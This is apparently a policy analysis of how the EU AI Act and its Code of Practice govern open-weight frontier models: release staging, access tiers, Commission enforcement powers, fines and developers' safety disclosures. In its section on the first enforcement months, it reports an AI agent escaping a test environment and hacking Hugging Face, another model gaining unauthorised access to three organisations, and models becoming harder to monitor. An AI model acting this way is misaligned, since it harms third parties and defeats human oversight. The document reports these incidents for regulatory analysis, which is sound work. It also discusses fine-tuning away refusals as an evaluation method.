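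Frontier weights matter more to organisations that have the hardware to run them and don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. A European hospital group or defence ministry may value an open model because no company or government can switch it off. A recall mechanism that worked against criminals would also work against the hospital or ministry, so making a model fully recallable would remove this advantage.

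The Code gives developers little room to weigh such benefits against a dangerous capability, because Measure 4.1, its rule on acceptable risk, doesn't mention economic value. Benefits matter more when the Commission decides whether a restriction is proportionate, and when a developer chooses between ways of reducing the same risk. They can also affect the risk itself if, for instance, defenders would use the open model to fix more flaws than attackers could exploit.

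### Releasing in stages

A developer can ease much of the conflict by releasing a model in stages. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested starting with research papers and the architecture, then offering an API, and publishing the weights once the developer understands the model's safety better. Under the Code, staged release counts as a mitigation.

Companies already delay publishing weights, but for very different lengths of time. xAI launched its Grok-1 model in a chatbot in November 2023 and published the weights about four months later. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot AI planned an 11-day delay for Kimi K3. Outsiders can infer little from a delay about how well the company used it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* could not establish what safety testing xAI had done on Grok-1 before publishing the weights.

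If a developer hosts the model before publishing the weights, it can see which dangerous requests people make, how they get around refusals and which tools they connect. But these users have the safeguarded model, so the developer has to run its own fine-tuning attacks at the same time. It should also decide beforehand which results would stop publication. Otherwise, it will be hard to delay or cancel publication when customers expect the weights on a fixed date.

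A longer delay also gives other developers time to match the model and defenders months to prepare. Epoch AI has put the gap between open and closed frontier models at six months to a year, so a delay of that length will often be enough for others to catch up. The developer loses some of the attention that a new open model attracts, but users still get weights they can keep.

### Tiers of access

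Özcan and colleagues go further and propose matching access to a model's demonstrated safety. Low-risk models would remain open to everyone. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, the developer would check researchers' credentials before giving them the weights, as the dbGaP and UK Biobank repositories do before sharing sensitive medical data. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where the weights stay with the operator. A developer that could find no safe way to release a model would withhold it.

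Combined with the Code's acceptance decision, the proposal could work like this:

| What the assessment supports | Form of access | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptable even after full elicitation, with a margin for better tools | Public weights | Almost nothing |
| Risk acceptable only among vetted users | Vetted downloads | A user's permission, but not a leaked copy |
| Risk acceptable only if the weights stay with the developer | Sandbox | All access |
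| Risk acceptable only with filters and monitoring | API | All access |
| Risk unacceptable in every setting | None | Nothing to undo |

Vetted downloads are the weakest tier, because one leak makes the weights public. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.99^20) and about 87% with 200. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and a copy appeared on a file-sharing network about a week later. A developer should treat wide vetted access as likely to become public access, and use a sandbox if public access would be unacceptable.

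Sandboxes need money and staff, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers may also distrust an environment that the developer can monitor or close, particularly if they are looking for faults in the developer's model. An independent operator, such as a university or a public institute, could reduce that distrust.

Toh and Jain would decide access more strictly. They rate a system's capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety, and assign it to the highest tier that any of these indicates. Systems in the top tier would never be available for download. This avoids most of the problem of recalling released weights, but it could block the release of a model that matches the frontier in mathematics or translation and adds little risk when its capabilities are fully elicited. The approach in *Beyond the Binary* fits the Act better because it bases the decision on evidence about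 the particular model.

Both proposals require someone to set common thresholds. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a possible weapons risk in 2025, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that outscored it on a general index. The comparison shows how much two companies' standards could differ, though Özcan and colleagues recognise that the index did not measure weapons risk, so it doesn't prove that R1 was unsafe to publish. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, while Toh and Jain would let independent bodies assign the tiers. Without common thresholds, two signatories of the Code could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous weights.

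## How are the duties enforced?

Only the European Commission can enforce the duties in Chapter V, which it does through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but they can only ask the Commission to act against a model's provider. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

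Full enforcement against models released before 2 August 2025 cannot begin until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after that 2025 date, so the AI Office can already act on it.

The Act gives the Commission four main powers, and open weights affect each of them differently.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What changes with open weights |
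|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | The developer has no logs from downloaded copies |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model and demand access to it | The AI Office can download and test the model without the developer's help |
| Article 93 | Request compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | An order can stop official downloads but doesn't reach existing copies |
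| Article 101 | Fine the provider | Free release doesn't lower the maximum fine, but collecting it abroad may be hard |

### Requests for information

The Commission can request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.

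The power to request additional information is useful for exempt open-source models, whose developers don't have to keep a technical file. The AI Office can still ask such a developer how much compute it used to train the model and how it arrived at the figure.

The developer of an open-weight systemic-risk model has to hand over the same test results and risk assessments as the developer of a closed one. If the AI Office asks how people use downloaded copies, the developer can truthfully answer that it has no logs, but it can be fined for ignoring the question or giving a misleading answer.

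The Commission seems to start with requests rather than fines. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company doesn't reply to a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores both. The wording of Article 101 doesn't require a second request.

### Testing a model without its developer

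Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it received under Article 91 is insufficient to check whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its systemic risks. The Office must consult the AI Board before either type of evaluation and may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) and have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API, and to source code, weights and the servers that host the model. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider doesn't see which tests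 the evaluators run.

Experts must be independent of the provider, and the Commission looks at their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can keep a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

The AI Office doesn't need a formal decision to test a downloadable model, because anyone can download the weights. It can run the model on its own machines, fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and repeat an attack thousands of times without the developer knowing.

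But an informal test has limited legal effect. Before the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93(1)(b), it needs an evaluation "carried out in accordance with Article 92". The AI Office could use an informal test to decide which models to evaluate formally, but it would then have to consult the Board and follow the Article 92 procedure.

The Commission also needs enough hardware to run the tests. At 16 bits each, the 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open take up about 1.6 terabytes, so loading them into memory takes three servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips per server. The Commission could ask Meta to host the model instead, but it would then depend on the developer again.

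The AI Office may need evidence that only the developer has, such as an unpublished version of the model, the training data or the results of earlier tests. Its own tests can show that a model is dangerous today, but not that the developer assessed it badly before release, because attackers' tools may have improved since. To establish that the assessment was bad, the AI Office has to compare its results with the developer's original documents.

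### Measures and emergency orders

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider in breach of Article 53 or 54 take measures to comply. For example, it can tell an open-weight developer to publish a missing training summary or appoint a representative. The Commission has no express power under that article to order a developer to carry out a safety evaluation it skipped, because that duty is in Article 55. Instead, it would have to evaluate the model itself and then request mitigation, restrict the model's supply, or fine the developer for the breach.

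A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments during the structured dialogue. The European Commission can make them binding and then declare that it has no further grounds for action. For an open-weight developer, the most useful commitments would probably concern the next model, such as a promise to keep its weights private until outside evaluators have finished testing. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise.

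The implementing regulation also allows the Commission, in urgent cases, to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including a ban on making a model available. This requires an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The power could matter more for open weights than for any other kind of release, because an order issued before the weights go online can prevent copies from spreading, while one issued a week later can only stop the official supply.

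This power has two weaknesses. First, the Commission has to know about the release in time, which is unlikely for a model below the compute threshold. Second, the Act doesn't expressly provide for interim measures against model providers, although the Digital Services Act does for online platforms. A developer could argue that the Commission was entitled to write rules of procedure but not to give itself a new power. No such order appears to be public so far, so no court has had to decide the question.

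### How large can a fine be?

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion, even if it earns nothing from the model.

The €15 million ceiling is harsh for small developers, since a laboratory with €20 million in revenue could in theory lose three quarters of it to a fine. Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for small companies, but the Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

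The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act, failed to answer a request properly, refused to give access for an evaluation or failed to carry out a requested measure. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice, so signing the Code can benefit even a provider that later breaks the rules.

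Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the file. If the Commission then imposes the fine, the provider can challenge it before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing infringement, the period starts when the infringement ends. Suppose a developer publishes a systemic-risk model in March 2027 without any risk assessment, then completes a proper one in March 2028. The infringement plausibly ends with the late assessment, so the Commission would have until March 2033. Formal steps such as an information request restart the five-year period, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

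### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for some providers, found them less simple than the title suggests. According to his *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers to have already classified their models, written their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

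Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

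Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but not all providers, because the Commission was already in close contact with several of them. She didn't name the recipients, so public information doesn't show whether the AI Office has asked any developer about an open-weight release.

The publicly known cases involve closed models. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has asked how many incidents there were, where they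 affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it has also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

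The outcome could affect open-weight developers too. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the Commission may struggle to show any infringement of Article 55 before a model's first release, and would have little legal basis for an interim order to stop that release. The argument would be weaker for a developer that already offers the model through an API and plans to publish the weights later, because that model is already on the market.

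### Complaints and staff

The AI Office also relies on others to report problems. It has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers and a complaints tool that any person or organisation can use, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model and think its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55.

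Whistleblowers could be especially valuable for open-weight models. Outsiders can test a published model, but only people inside the company know whether managers ignored a worrying result before they published the model. A company that builds on the model is better placed to notice missing documentation, but it can't complain about that if the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. It can still complain about a missing training summary.

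The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team of that size can't fine-tune and attack every new frontier model, so it has to choose a few and use outside experts. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

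In November, three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, published an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. When a model's weights are open, the AI Office can rerun the developer's tests, but it can't tell from the weights how much compute was used in training.

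### Who signed the Code?

The European Commission announced 26 signatories of the Code on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, it listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including several smaller companies that publish weights, such as the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the French developer Pleias.

Meta publicly refused to sign the Code for general-purpose models, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. It has, however, signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are missing from the Commission's list of signatories to the general-purpose code, and no major Chinese model developer has signed the content-marking code either.

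Huxiu's article argues that Chinese developers face pressure from both Europe and China, because signing up in order to win European customers might lead China to restrict exports of frontier weights. It also states that Chinese frontier models with 70 billion parameters or more must meet the systemic-risk duties, but the Act contains no such rule. Developers have to count their training compute instead.

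### What developers have published

The table compares what seven developers have made public about the safety of their open-weight models. It includes documents they wrote for other purposes, because few of them mention the Act.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Public safety framework | Evaluations of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework | gpt-oss model card and the study of malicious fine-tuning |
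| Google | Yes | Frontier Safety Framework | Gemma 3 report, including a test of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction |
| Mistral AI | Yes | None appears to be public | Model cards and benchmarks, mostly about performance |
| Meta | No | Frontier AI Framework | Llama 4 model card, with a description of tests for weapons, cyber and child-safety risks |
| DeepSeek | No | Policy on releasing weights, published on 3 December 2026 | Safety tests published with its R1 paper in 2025 |
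| Alibaba | No | None appears to be public | Qwen3 technical report, mostly about performance |
| Moonshot AI | No | None appears to be public | Kimi K2 technical report, with automated jailbreak tests |

OpenAI's record is the most useful for judging an open release because it covers what happens after someone removes the refusals. Google tested Gemma 3's weapons knowledge with multiple-choice questions and described it as low. The test is helpful, but it measures recall more than practical assistance. Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 show how often prompts alone can defeat its safeguards, which matters less when people can fine-tune the weights.

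None of these seven developers appears to have published a summary of a Model Report for an open-weight model. This isn't evidence of a breach, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Signatories send the full reports to the AI Office in confidence. Mistral may have sent the AI Office a detailed framework that nobody else has seen. Companies that haven't signed the Code don't have to write a Model Report.

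Many of these models probably don't have safety duties. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model. On the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, with 50% utilisation, that comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 model, which has 22 billion active parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are less than half the 10^25 FLOP threshold, though neither fully accounts for synthetic data. OpenAI's study of malicious fine-tuning, the best public example of what Article 55 calls for, therefore probably tested a model that Article 55 didn't cover.

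There is too little public information to rank these companies by compliance, but there is enough to see whose claims outsiders can check. For instance, anyone can repeat Moonshot's jailbreak tests on the published weights, but only the AI Office can judge a risk assessment that a company keeps private.

### Developers without an EU office

Non-EU providers that don't qualify for the open-source exemption must give their EU representative a written mandate. The AI Office can ask for a copy in an official EU language and can address the representative in addition to or instead of the provider (Article 54, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

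The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, but the Commission may not be able to fine the representative, since Article 101 applies only to providers. If the representative resigns because the developer won't comply, the developer is in breach for not having one, and the Commission can act on that breach.

Exempt open-source developers need no representative, but the Commission can fine them too if they ignore its requests.

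Collecting a fine is harder. The Commission can enforce one against property in the EU, such as bank accounts or payments that European customers owe the developer, but courts elsewhere generally don't collect another government's regulatory penalties. Data-protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, at least €20 million. Clearview has no EU office, and it called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

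How much this matters depends on what else the developer sells in Europe. Meta earns a large part of its revenue there, so it can't easily ignore the Commission. Alibaba also has European business to protect, and Huxiu notes that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software. A laboratory that earns nothing in the EU and is connected to Europe only by a download page on an American website has much less to lose.

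In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot after the company said that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores at about the same time, but people in Italy could still download the model weights. A similar order under the AI Act could cut a developer off from its European app and API customers without stopping people from using its open models.

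European companies that build on these models may influence developers more than the threat of a fine does. From December 2027, some of these companies will need detailed information about the model inside a high-risk product, which gives them a good reason to choose a supplier that answers their questions. A developer that wants those customers has to cooperate to some extent, even if its weights are free.

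The AI Office has the least influence over a developer that wants neither European customers nor European revenue. It still doesn't need that developer's consent to download the model, test it and warn the companies and public bodies that use it, but it can do this only after the model is released.
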